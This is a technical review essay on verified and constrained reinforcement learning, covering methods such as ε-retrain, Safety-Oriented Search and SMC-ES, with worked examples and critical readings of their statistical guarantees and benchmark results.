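He, Huang and colleagues emphasize the comparison between VIA and RCPO, a Lagrangian method that subtracts the cost, weighted by a multiplier, from the reward. RCPO had the lowest average cost but VIA had the higher safety rate, so they conclude that verification reveals risks that don't show up in the average. The evidence for this is weak, because the two average costs differ by 0.35, while each varied by about 1.5 between seeds. VIA also had a lower collision rate, which would have ranked it above RCPO without any verifier.

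The table also shows that the safety rate is a poor measure of safety over whole runs. TD3, trained without constraints, has a higher rate than all four constrained alternatives to VIA, although it crashed in 15% of its runs. Even in VIA's runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states passed the check. The check covers a single control interval, so it has the same weakness as the one-step filter for the braking car. According to the paper, only the bounds on the actions are guaranteed. The collision test samples nine actions and does not prove that the closed loop is safe.

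A test on a larger physical robot supports the same conclusion. Over 500 trials, the success rate fell to 90.0% and the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, but the safety rate stayed almost the same, at 99.2%. He, Huang and colleagues interpret the steady safety rate as a sign that the safety margins carried over to the real world. It could equally mean that the measure is insensitive to whatever caused the additional collisions.

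Training did not use the verifier's results. He, Huang and colleagues suggest as future work that the width of the action bounds, or the verification result for each state, could serve as a further cost. One run took about 3.8 minutes to verify, so verifying all 7,000 training runs would take about 18 days if they were of similar length. A learner that used this verifier would therefore have to select the states worth checking.

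## Retraining a reinforcement learner where it broke the rules: ε-retrain

Reinforcement learning usually starts each training episode in a random state, so an agent that has crashed in an awkward corner may not return there for a long time. ε-retrain keeps a list of regions around past failures and starts many of the new episodes in them. Marzari, Donti and colleagues developed the method in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024). Two of them, Luca Marzari and Enrico Marchesini, had already worked on measuring how much of a dangerous region a policy handles wrongly, and on using that measurement during training.

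### Rules as conditions on inputs and outputs

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, trained a small wheeled robot to reach goals without a map. Its network receives 11 laser distances plus the distance and direction of the goal, all scaled to fixed ranges. It gives each possible movement a score, and the robot makes the movement with the highest one. The rule "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward" becomes

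x₅ ∈ [0, 0.05], all other laser readings ∈ [0, 1], x₁₁ and x₁₂ ∈ [−1, 1] ⇒ a ≠ 4,

where x₅ is the forward laser reading, x₁₁ and x₁₂ locate the goal, and action 4 is the forward movement. The wide intervals make the rule apply wherever the goal is and whatever lies to the sides. The threshold of 0.05 is the distance that the robot needs to turn away at full speed. Two similar rules forbid turning left or right towards a close obstacle. The paper calls such rules task-level properties.

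A verifier normally reports whether the input box contains any violation. The violation rate is the share of the box's volume in which the policy picks the forbidden action. To bound this rate, a verifier splits the box and computes guaranteed output ranges for each piece. Suppose the forbidden action is "forward" and the verifier cuts the box into eight equal pieces. It proves that the policy never picks "forward" in five pieces and always picks it in two, but it cannot decide the eighth. The violation rate then lies between 25% and 37.5%, and splitting the undecided piece narrows the range.

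This is too slow to do at every training step, so Marchesini and colleagues estimate the rate by running the network on random points from the box. They compared the two approaches on ten policies from various stages of training. The formal tool ProVe took about 2 minutes 37 seconds on average and found a mean violation rate of 76.53% over the three rules. Sampling 100 points took 0.053 seconds and gave 76.00%, and 10,000 points took 0.060 seconds and gave 76.17%.

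The agreement at 100 points is due in large part to averaging over ten policies and three rules. When the rate is near 76%, a single estimate from 100 points is typically off by about 4 percentage points. Sampling also can't prove that a rate is zero.

Even an exact rate is not the probability of a crash, because it weights every point in the box equally. Many combinations of laser readings match no real arrangement of walls, and the robot encounters some of the possible ones far more often than others.

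### Choosing among mutated policies

An earlier method used sampled rule checks to choose between policies. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it Safety-Oriented Search (SOS). It runs on top of an ordinary learner such as PPO and stores the states in which the agent incurred a cost. At regular intervals it interrupts the usual updates with a small evolutionary search:

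1. Copy the current policy several times and add random noise to the weights of each copy.
2. Try out every copy, and keep those with at least as much reward as the original and no more cost.
3. From these and the original, pick the policy with the lowest estimated violation rate, and continue training from it.

Plain random noise can ruin a network, because some weights affect its behaviour much more than others. SOS therefore divides the noise on each weight by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly the policy's outputs react to that weight in the stored unsafe states. If the noise is 0.02 for two weights with sensitivities of 2 and 0.1, the first weight changes by 0.01 and the second by 0.2, and each change shifts the output by about 0.02. The mutated policies take slightly different actions near past failures. The noise does not favour safer actions, so any improvement in safety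 has to come from the selection.

SOS checks the rules by running the network on sampled inputs and taking the smallest and largest value of each output as its range. The true range may be wider, so this check can miss violations that an over-approximation would catch. With 60 samples, the violation rate differed from the formally computed one by less than 0.5%, and the check was more than 70 times faster than formal verification. Training on one task took a couple of hours, and Marchesini and colleagues estimate that it would have taken over 48 hours with formal verification in the loop.

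They tested SOS in Safety Gym with ten random seeds. Their three rules, which told the robot to turn or back away from close hazards, covered 98.7% of the unsafe states it visited. SOS earned about as much reward as plain PPO at about the same cost as PPO-Lagrangian. The costs were similar partly because they set the constrained methods' cost limit to the level SOS had reached, so the difference in reward is more informative. PPO-Lagrangian earned less, often learning to stand still or drive in circles. SOS added only about 4% to PPO's training time because the copies can run in parallel. They left out the rule check for a four-legged robot because rules were hard to write without knowing how its legs move.

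Further experiments on one task separated the effects of SOS's components. A version that chose the copy with the lowest cost instead of the lowest violation rate still did better than the other methods, but not as well as full SOS. Versions that used plain noise, or measured sensitivity in arbitrary states, earned less reward and had a higher cost than ordinary PPO. This is surprising, because the selection should keep the original policy unless a copy matches or beats it. Some copies probably passed by luck, since each had only a limited number of trial runs.

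### Turning the violation rate into a penalty

The 2023 method subtracts the violation rate from the reward. When the robot's state lies inside the box of one or more rules, the learner samples points from those boxes and computes the share at which the policy would choose the forbidden action. If driving forward is forbidden and the policy would do it at 40 of 100 sampled points, the penalty is 0.4. An ordinary collision cost is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, so the learner has to crash many times to learn which nearby states are dangerous. With the violation rate, the learner can check the policy at those states without driving the robot into them, and it needs no separate cost critic.

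Hand-written rules miss some unsafe states. In one navigation task, the robot's unsafe states matched fewer than one rule on average. The learner therefore adds a rule whenever the robot enters an unsafe state. The new rule puts a box of fixed size around that state and forbids the action that led to it. It does not forbid other actions from the same state, even though they may be just as dangerous.

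Marchesini and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and tested the best policy from each seed in a larger, unfamiliar room with fixed and moving obstacles. In simulation, the robot could pass through the obstacles but was penalized for doing so.

| Method | Goals reached | Cost | Violation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| PPO with collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
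| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

Agents trained with the violation penalty reached three times as many goals as PPO-Lagrangian agents at almost the same cost. They also beat agents trained with the collision penalty on all three measures, although the collision-penalty results varied a lot between seeds.

The formal tool was used only after training. In the room with moving obstacles, the verified violation rates for the three rules added up to 0.31 with the violation penalty, 0.37 with PPO-Lagrangian, 0.44 with the collision penalty and 1.00 with plain PPO. With fixed obstacles, the sum was 1.11 for the violation penalty and about 1.2 for each of the others, a small difference given how much the individual rates varied between seeds.

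### How ε-retrain collects and reuses failures

ε-retrain does not need written rules during training. It needs a signal that marks each violation and a simulator that can start from a chosen state. The procedure has four steps:

1. When the agent violates the preference at step t, take the previous state, sₜ₋₁, and put an interval of width ω around each of its features. The resulting box is a retrain area.
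2. Compare the box with the stored ones. The distance between two intervals is the gap between their lower ends or between their upper ends, whichever is larger. If this distance is at most β for every feature, merge the boxes by taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. Otherwise, store the new box separately.
3. Start the next run in a random state from a random retrain area with probability ε, and anywhere in the state space with probability 1 − ε.
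4. Lower ε gradually as training proceeds.

For example, let ω = 0.05 and β = 0.03. For one laser reading, a stored area has the interval from 0.03 to 0.08 and a new one has the interval from 0.05 to 0.10. Both ends differ by 0.02, so if the other features are also close, the two areas merge and the interval becomes 0.03 to 0.10. Another crash with an interval from 0.07 to 0.12 stays separate, because the lower ends are 0.04 apart. Since a new interval always has width ω, merging never widens a stored one beyond ω + β, which is 0.08 here. Merging also keeps frequent failures from being sampled far more than rare ones, because a hundred similar crashes can end up in a single area, which the learner samples no more often than an area from one crash.

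At the start of training ε is 1, so every run begins in a retrain area once there is one. In the best settings that Marzari and colleagues found, ε falls linearly to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training and then stays there. They justify the decay as a way to avoid getting stuck with a poor choice of start states. In their theoretical discussion ε goes to zero, but in the experiments half of the runs still started in retrain areas at the end of training.

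ε-retrain gets all its feedback from violations in simulation. It uses formal verification only to assess the finished policies, so verification results don't affect the retrain areas, the reward, the start states or the policy. The two earlier methods came closer to a verification loop because they checked rules during training, but they did so by sampling. They used formal tools for comparison, and the 2023 work also used them for the final assessment.

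Going back one step from the violation works for a slow robot that can turn away quickly, but it would be too little for the braking car, whose last chance to avoid the wall comes about 20 steps before the crash.

### What the improvement guarantee covers

The theory behind ε-retrain extends that of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. TRPO predicts how much a new policy will gain from states that the old policy visited, so the prediction is off to the extent that the new policy visits different ones. If the two policies disagree with probability at most α in every state, the error is at most

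4α²γk/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and k is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action. An update with a predicted gain above this bound is certain to raise the return.

With mixed start states, Marzari and colleagues replace k with (1 − ε)k + εk′, where k′ is the largest advantage on runs from the retrain areas. Because k covers the whole state space, k′ cannot be larger, so the new bound is at worst the same as the old one. Both bounds are very cautious. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the old bound is 3.96k, so even a policy that changes only 1% of its choices would need a predicted gain of almost four times the largest advantage. If k′ is half of k and ε is 0.5, the new bound is 2.97k.

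The guarantee applies to the return averaged over the mixed start states. Suppose that, at ε = 0.5, an update raises the return from retrain areas from 2 to 5 and lowers the return from ordinary starts from 10 to 9. The mixed return rises from 6 to 7, so the update counts as an improvement even though the policy is now worse at the original task. A higher return can also come with more violations, because the reward includes only a small penalty for them. The guarantee also assumes exact advantages and a strict limit on each policy change. TRPO approximates these conditions, and PPO relaxes them further.

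### Results in locomotion, power networks and navigation

Marzari and colleagues added ε-retrain to PPO, TRPO and the Lagrangian versions of both, and compared the four methods with and without it. They trained each version on four tasks with 50 seeds per task, 1,600 training runs in total. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, which was 0.74 m/s for Hopper and 3.21 m/s for HalfCheetah. The third task was to schedule generators in a power network within its operating limits, and the fourth was to steer a wheeled robot to goals without collisions.

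Without Lagrange multipliers, ε-retrain clearly reduced the cost in both running tasks. It also lowered the return, as expected, since the reward grows with speed and the rule limits speed. In the power network, ε-retrain reduced violations and learned faster. In navigation, it improved both cost and return for PPO. TRPO with ε-retrain reached a higher return than plain TRPO, but its final cost was no lower, and was slightly higher in one plot.

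The following table gives the share of training steps at which the Lagrangian methods violated their constraint.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power network | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| with ε-retrain | 0.04 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| with ε-retrain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The effect was large in the running tasks and small in navigation. It was harmful in the power network, where starting in unstable situations led to more violations. The retrain areas there began as single states (ω = 0) because small changes can have large effects in a power network, so a state near a failure need not be dangerous itself. In the running tasks, all the methods met their limits by the end of training and the plain Lagrangian versions earned more reward, so ε-retrain is most useful in such tasks when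 violations during training matter. It still had a benefit in the power network, where its policies eventually learned to manage the grid and the plain Lagrangian ones did not do so efficiently.

For navigation, the researchers also formally verified the trained policies on three retrain areas, measuring the share of each area in which the policy chose speeds high enough to cause a collision. This share was lower overall with ε-retrain. But the areas were collected while training the ε-retrain agents, which had practised starting from such places, while the other agents had not. A fairer test would also use areas where the other agents failed. Trials on a physical robot, some with its laser scanner partly covered, also favoured ε-retrain, but the paper illustrates them with a video and gives no success rates.

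### From single decisions to whole runs

A policy can obey a rule at every step and still crash. Suppose the rule for the braking car is "if the wall is within 30 m, brake fully". A policy that always does so has a violation rate of zero, but it still hits the wall if it reaches 30 m at 20 m/s. A better rule would use the stopping distance, but to write it the designer has to work out the car's braking dynamics by hand, and the proof is only as good as that work. Moving obstacles make this harder, because a robot that obeys all three navigation rules may still drive into the path of one that is approaching.

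The opposite error can also occur, when a policy breaks a rule only on inputs that it never meets. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this for policies with a memory, whose decisions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. A verifier that allows every value within an interval for each memory cell includes many combinations that no history could produce. The paper's method, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier on memory states from actual runs to recognise feasible ones. It then samples feasible states and estimates the share that leads to a forbidden action, with a stated error and confidence. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as finding a single violation, which is NP-complete. For a team of robots, RNN-ProVe reports the result for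 the worst one. The estimate takes the past into account, but it covers only one decision at one fixed observation, not what happens afterwards.

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) comes closer to covering whole runs. The method uses collisions during training to find parts of the state space where the policy is prone to unsafe behaviour, enumerates the unsafe regions there with a probabilistic tool, and removes them. The remaining states form the safe set for a control barrier function, which is non-negative on that set and helps a controller keep the robot inside it. The paper argues that this set is valid because it is compact (closed and bounded). Compactness alone does not ensure that the robot can stay inside the set, because that also depends on the dynamics. For instance, if every state within 2 m of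 the wall is removed, the set still includes the state where the car is 3 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and from there the car cannot avoid leaving the set.

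## Evolutionary search with statistical verification: SMC-ES

ε-retrain learns from crashes, but verification comes only after training has ended. SMC-ES, which Curcio and colleagues published in July 2026, puts the verifier inside the loop. It combines an evolution strategy, which improves a policy by random perturbation, with statistical model checking, which tests the policy on freshly drawn runs and returns any failures to the search. The final output is a policy, a return it should reach, and a bound on how often it breaks a constraint or misses that return.

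Alternating search with statistical checks predates its use on neural networks. Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025) used it in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* to design the controls of a simulated industrial system with 1,276 equations in a few hours on an ordinary workstation. Picchiami's *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems* describes the same approach and a related one that designs drug treatments on a computer model of a patient. These problems have few parameters to tune compared with a neural network, so Curcio and colleagues kept the verifier and replaced the optimiser.

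### Climbing without gradients

An evolution strategy treats the policy as a list θ of the network's weights and needs only one score for each policy it tries. It doesn't need a critic, a probability for each action or a differentiable simulator.

Each step draws n/2 random vectors ζᵢ from a standard normal distribution. Every vector gives two new policies, θ + σζᵢ and θ − σζᵢ, where σ is a small number. If the simulator gives them the scores hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻, the search direction and the update are

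g = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) ζᵢ, θ ← θ + αg,

where the sum runs over the n/2 pairs and α is the learning rate. A perturbation that helps pulls the weights towards itself, and one that hurts pushes them the other way. Pairing cancels whatever the two scores have in common, so a large constant in the score adds no noise.

Suppose a policy has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both at 0, and the score near this point is 10 + 6θ₁ − 2θ₂. The search isn't given this formula. In this example, σ is 0.1 and the two random vectors are (1, −0.5) and (−0.2, 1).

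| Vector ζ | Score at θ + σζ | Score at θ − σζ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 10.70 | 9.30 | 1.40 |
| (−0.2, 1) | 9.68 | 10.32 | −0.64 |

With n = 4, the direction is g = ¼[1.40 · (1, −0.5) − 0.64 · (−0.2, 1)] = (0.382, −0.335). The score rises fastest along (6, −2), about 23 degrees from g. A step along g with α = 0.5 raises the score from 10 to about 11.5. With thousands of weights, a few pairs would give a much poorer direction, so the method needs many simulations.

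As written, the SMC-ES paper lists θ + σζ first in each pair and subtracts its score from that of θ − σζ, which would move the policy toward lower scores. This looks like a notation error, since *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) defines the pairs in the opposite order, which gives the formula above.

Safety-Oriented Search, the earlier method, made mutated copies of a policy, kept the best one and discarded the rest. An evolution strategy uses every copy, including the bad ones, to decide how to change the policy next.

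### The scenario set

A scenario fixes the start state and all later disturbances, and the policy is deterministic, so the same policy in the same scenario always produces the same run. The learner can therefore store failures and replay them.

The problem that Curcio and colleagues would like to solve is to find the policy with the highest guaranteed return γ such that, in every possible scenario, the return is at least γ and the total constraint violation is zero. No algorithm can solve this for general nonlinear systems. SMC-ES therefore solves it for a finite set of scenarios, Σ, and tests whether the solution holds more widely:

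1. Sample start states, group similar ones and keep a representative of each group. These form the initial Σ.
2. Run the current policy on all of Σ. If it breaks no constraint and its lowest return beats the previous best, save it as the candidate.
3. Pick the Pareto-worst scenarios for this policy, test the perturbed policies on those alone, and update the weights. Return to step 2 until the candidate stops improving or the budget runs out.
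4. Give the candidate to the verifier, which draws new scenarios at random. A scenario counts as a failure if the policy breaks any constraint or earns less than the claimed return, which is slightly below the lowest return on Σ.
5. If there are no failures, stop and return the policy. Otherwise add failing scenarios to Σ, up to a maximum number, and search again.

A scenario is Pareto-worst if no other scenario is at least as bad in both return and violation and worse in one of them. Suppose the policy gets these results in five scenarios:

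| Scenario | Return | Violation | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | no, B has a lower return |
| B | 60 | 0 | yes |
| C | 90 | 5 | yes |
| D | 70 | 2 | yes |
| E | 95 | 1 | no, C is worse on both |

The search now simulates each perturbed policy three times instead of five. The saving grows as counterexamples accumulate.

The score h is the augmented Lagrangian, which is the return minus a linear and a quadratic penalty on violations. The multipliers adapt as before, but they matter less than in PPO-Lagrangian, where a penalty that is slightly too low leaves a policy that slightly breaks the limit. In SMC-ES the penalty only guides the search, because step 2 rejects any candidate with a violation above zero anywhere in Σ.

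The first search averages each perturbed policy's results over the selected scenarios, which gives fast progress. Searches after a failed verification use the lowest return and highest violation instead, with a smaller learning rate. They stop once the policy satisfies all the constraints on the enlarged set of scenarios and reaches the return already claimed.

The braking car shows how the set Σ determines the policy. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the distance θ from the wall at which the car starts to brake fully, and later braking earns more reward. The car starts far from the wall, at a speed drawn uniformly between 5 and 20 m/s. If Σ contains only the speeds 10 and 15 m/s, whose stopping distances are 10 m and 22.5 m, the search settles just above the longer distance, say at θ = 23 m. This policy crashes at every speed above 15.2 m/s, or in 32% of the starts, so the verifier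 soon finds failures. If one of them starts at 19.9 m/s, the car needs 39.6 m to stop, and the next search settles at about θ = 39.7 m.

### How many clean runs are enough

Statistical model checking treats each run as a coin toss with an unknown probability p of a violation. The network's size affects only how long each run takes to simulate.

The simplest test accepts a policy if N independent runs are all clean. A policy with violation probability p passes with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is above the tolerated level ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the chance of accepting such a policy to at most δ, it is therefore enough that

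(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 clean runs suffice. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses the same formula to decide whether a simulated system is stuck in a loop. If any exit would have a probability of at least 1/3, six attempts without an exit give 90% confidence that no exit exists.

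The 99% confidence means that a policy with p above 1% would fail the test at least 99 times out of 100. A policy that passed may still have less than a 99% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how often the training method produces good policies. If it produced only bad ones, every policy that passed would be bad.

Curcio and colleagues take their verifier from Esposito and colleagues and do not restate its stopping rule. They report that passing requires "well over 1000" consecutive successful scenarios, more than twice the 459 that the simple test needs. Their later paper on Curr-ES describes the rule as sequential estimation of the violation probability. That would explain the difference, since estimating a probability takes more scenarios than showing that it is small.

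*Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) compares several bounds on the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. The oldest, Okamoto's, works for any true probability but requires more runs than necessary when that probability is close to 0 or 1. Massart's bound is sharper but depends on the unknown probability, so the paper's method first computes a confidence interval for the probability and then applies the bound to the value in the interval that requires the most runs. To estimate a probability of 5% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, Okamoto's bound requires 18,445 runs and Massart's 3,283.

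For the values in SMC-ES, ε = δ = 1%, the formulas give the following numbers.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Accept only if all runs are clean | 459 |
| Two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, no violations seen | 528 |
| Massart's bound, true probability just above 1% | about 1,400 |
| Okamoto's bound, any true probability | 26,492 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation. After 1,000 runs with no failures, its upper limit on the failure probability is 0.53%. The Hoeffding interval, which is based on the same inequality as Okamoto's bound, has an upper limit of 5.1%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval.

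Given the longer test, SMC-ES's policies are probably safer than certified. By the simple formula, 1,000 clean runs give 99% confidence that p is below 0.46%.

Good policies can also fail the check. A policy that violates its constraints in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the tolerated rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation. A failed check shows that the policy can violate its constraints, but not that it does so in more than 1% of runs.

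In the car example, the policy that brakes at 39.7 m crashes only at speeds above 19.92 m/s, which make up 0.5% of the starts. It would pass a test of 459 runs one time in ten. The resulting certificate would be correct, even though the car hits the wall at 1.7 m/s whenever it starts at 20 m/s.

### Trying until something passes

SMC-ES may test many policies before one passes, and each test adds to the chance of accepting a bad one. Suppose ten successive candidates each violate their constraints in just over 1% of runs. With 459 runs per test, each candidate has about a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

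If the verifier runs K tests, each at level δ, the probability that any bad policy passes is at most Kδ. This bound holds even though each candidate depends on the failures of the previous one, because each policy is fixed before the verifier draws its scenarios. A bad policy therefore passes its test with probability at most δ, whatever happened earlier, and summing over the K tests gives at most Kδ.

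The correctness proof of SMC-ES doesn't account for the number of verification attempts. It applies the theorem for a single verification to the policy that the loop returns, and every verification uses the same δ. In the Curr-ES paper, Curcio and colleagues stress that verification starts from scratch after each failure and that the guarantee covers only the final policy. Using fresh scenarios prevents a policy from passing just because it has already trained on the test cases, but it doesn't compensate for repeated attempts.

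One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. If the k-th test uses the level δₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), the levels sum to δ however long the loop continues, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all but the first term cancel. The number of clean runs then grows slowly:

| Attempt k | Level δₖ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 528 |
| 2 | 0.17% | 637 |
| 3 | 0.083% | 706 |
| 10 | 0.0091% | 926 |
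| 20 | 0.0024% | 1,060 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1,376 |

A sound version would therefore take little extra computation. The existing test is already long enough to make up for most of the missing correction. A policy with a violation probability of 1% has only a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation, so even 231 such attempts would accept a bad policy less than 1% of the time. The plots in the SMC-ES paper give the number of verifications for each training run, so readers can apply the correction themselves. But this protection depends on the length of the test, and shortening it to 459 runs to save time would remove it.

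Attempts outside the loop also add to the number of tests. If an engineer trains with 20 random seeds and deploys the first policy that passes, the total includes every test run on the seeds tried up to that point.

A different mistake is to keep adding runs to a sample and stop as soon as its confidence interval is narrow enough. Jegourel and colleagues point out that UPPAAL-SMC does this and that the result doesn't generally have the stated accuracy. A test that requires a fixed number of runs without a failure avoids the problem, because it can stop early only if a run fails.

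### Pretrained policies under the same check

Curcio and colleagues first applied their verifier to policies that other people had trained, taken from the public collection RL Baselines3 Zoo. These policies control simulated walking robots: Humanoid (a human-like figure), Ant (four legs), Walker2d (two legs) and Hopper (one leg). The specification required the robots to avoid states that the simulator defines as unhealthy, such as a fall, but did not require any particular return.

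| Robot | Policies tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4 | none |
| Ant | 7 | ARS |
| Walker2d | 7 | TD3 |
| Hopper | 7 | PPO, TD3, ARS, TQC |

Of the 25 policies, 19 failed. Training had rewarded them for every step in a healthy state, so safety was part of their objective, though not a strict requirement. The results show only whether each policy failed, not how often, so a policy that falls once in 500 runs counts the same as one that falls in every other run.

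ARS passed on two of three robots, while the other algorithms together passed in four of 22 cases. ARS is closely related to the search in SMC-ES and perturbs weights in the same way, but it has no constraints or verifier. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but it raises the possibility that some of SMC-ES's success comes from its search method and not from the counterexamples. Curcio and colleagues do not report a version of SMC-ES that adds random scenarios instead of failing ones, which would separate the effect of the search from that of the counterexamples.

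### Verified returns beside published averages

SMC-ES found a policy that passed the check for all four robots. Its verified returns are listed below, next to averages that Curcio and colleagues took from earlier papers. Where two values appear, the sources disagree.

| Robot | SMC-ES, verified bound | Best published average | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 (DACER) | 9,335 / 6,555 | 6,869 |
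| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 (TD7) | 6,427 / 4,615 | 6,156 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 (TD7) | 6,200 / 5,681 | 4,831 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 (DACER) | 2,483 / 3,167 | 2,647 / 1,679 |

SMC-ES has the highest figure of any method on Humanoid, which is usually considered the hardest of these tasks. On Ant, it ranks fifth of eleven methods, 36% below the best.

The columns measure different things. A policy's verified bound is a return that it falls below in at most 1% of scenarios, and its average return is normally higher. Comparing SMC-ES's bound with an average therefore puts SMC-ES at a disadvantage, which makes its lead on Humanoid more impressive.

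The comparison favours SMC-ES in another respect. The published averages cover five to ten random seeds. Curcio and colleagues equate these seeds with scenarios, but in reinforcement learning a seed normally stands for a complete training run with its own initial weights and exploration. An average over seeds therefore includes the runs that went badly and indicates what a user can expect from the algorithm. SMC-ES has only one figure per task, taken from a single policy that passed verification, with no spread over repeated training.

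The theorem shows with 99% confidence that the Humanoid policy falls or misses its target return in at most 1% of runs from the simulator's usual start states. This is weaker than Curcio and colleagues' claim that the policy "guarantees that the Humanoid agent never falls regardless of its initial state".

Curcio and colleagues then added random errors with a standard deviation of 1% to the sensor readings and motor commands, and trained again. All the new policies passed. The verified return fell by 10% on Humanoid, 11% on Ant, 13% on Hopper and 27% on Walker2d. The noisy tasks took more search steps but fewer verifications. They attribute the fewer verifications to noise in training, which exposes the policy to many small deviations in each scenario and so leaves fewer unexpected cases for the verifier to find.

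### Six speed-limited robots

The clearest test of the constraints is six tasks from the benchmark Safety Gymnasium, in which a robot earns reward for speed but must stay below a speed limit. They include the two running tasks on which ε-retrain reduced violations. In the SMC-ES experiments, robots that can fall also had to stay upright. Curcio and colleagues compared SMC-ES with published results for eight constrained methods, and the table shows three of them. Each cell gives the return, followed by the average violation in brackets.

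| Robot | SMC-ES | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 (0) | 6,587 (18.95) | 6,621 (0) | 6,486 (0.22) |
| Ant | 3,016 (0) | 3,222 (5.43) | 3,071 (10.23) | 3,117 (14.10) |
| Walker2d | 3,099 (0) | 2,757 (4.90) | 1,704 (8.90) | 2,441 (20.15) |
| Hopper | 1,574 (0) | 1,348 (22.30) | 1,709 (11.11) | 1,713 (12.12) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 (0) | 3,025 (0) | 3,337 (1.09) | 2,738 (5.68) |
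| Swimmer | 158 (0) | 68 (27.68) | 109 (22.92) | 61 (20.46) |

SMC-ES has no violations on any task. The eight other methods average zero violations in only two of their 48 results. In those two, CPPO-PID, which adjusts its Lagrange multiplier by PID control, has a 5% higher return than SMC-ES on Humanoid, and PPO-Lagrangian has a 2% higher return on HalfCheetah.

Differences of this size may be chance. When Curcio and colleagues repeated the speed-limited tasks with noise, SMC-ES's verified return rose by 4% on Hopper and 1% on Humanoid. Noise makes a task harder, so these increases are probably due to luck in training. On Swimmer the return fell by 40%, to 94, below CPPO-PID's average without noise.

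There is also less evidence for the two zeros than for SMC-ES's. They are averages over ten assessments for each of several seeds. Even 100 runs without a violation would show only that the violation probability is below 4.5%, at 99% confidence. Either policy might pass the statistical check, but nobody has reported applying it to them.

The other 46 results don't show that the constrained methods failed at their own task, since a limit on average cost permits some violations and a learner rewarded for speed will incur as much cost as the limit allows. A limit of zero would make the problems more alike, but Lagrangian training handles that badly, as the AutoCost experiments showed. The table is therefore good evidence that SMC-ES can enforce a strict limit at a competitive return, but it is little help in judging which algorithm would do better if both had the same constraint, number of simulations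 and final check.

Cao and colleagues come closer to such a test. They trained policies for a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor with an evolution strategy and with SAC-Lagrangian, a constrained version of soft actor-critic, and applied the statistical check to the policies from both methods at ε = δ = 1%. With each method, they trained networks of five sizes, from 2 to 32 units in each of two hidden layers, at 50 and 100 control steps per second.

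| Task | Control steps per second | SAC-Lagrangian passed | Evolution strategy passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 50 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cart-pole | 100 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The check was easier for SAC-Lagrangian, whose policies had to meet only the safety constraints, while the others also had to reach their claimed return. But its training put it at a disadvantage. The networks were tiny, and Cao and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often relies on layers of up to 512 units to learn well. SAC-Lagrangian also received no counterexamples. It trained for about three hours on one processor core, while the evolution strategy used up to 1,000 cores for one to four hours on the cart-pole and sometimes more than ten on the quadrotor. A fair test of the feedback would also return failing scenarios to SAC-Lagrangian.

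### The price in computation

SMC-ES is fast only on a very large computer. Curcio and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 processor cores and estimated how long one core would need for the same simulations. The published baselines each used one graphics processor (GPU).

| Robot | SMC-ES, parallel | SMC-ES, one core | Baselines, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16.6 h | about 10,900 h | 5–20 h |
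| Ant | 8.7 h | about 5,750 h | 4–18 h |
| Walker2d | 8.1 h | about 3,200 h | 4–18 h |
| Hopper | 7.5 h | about 2,900 h | 4–18 h |

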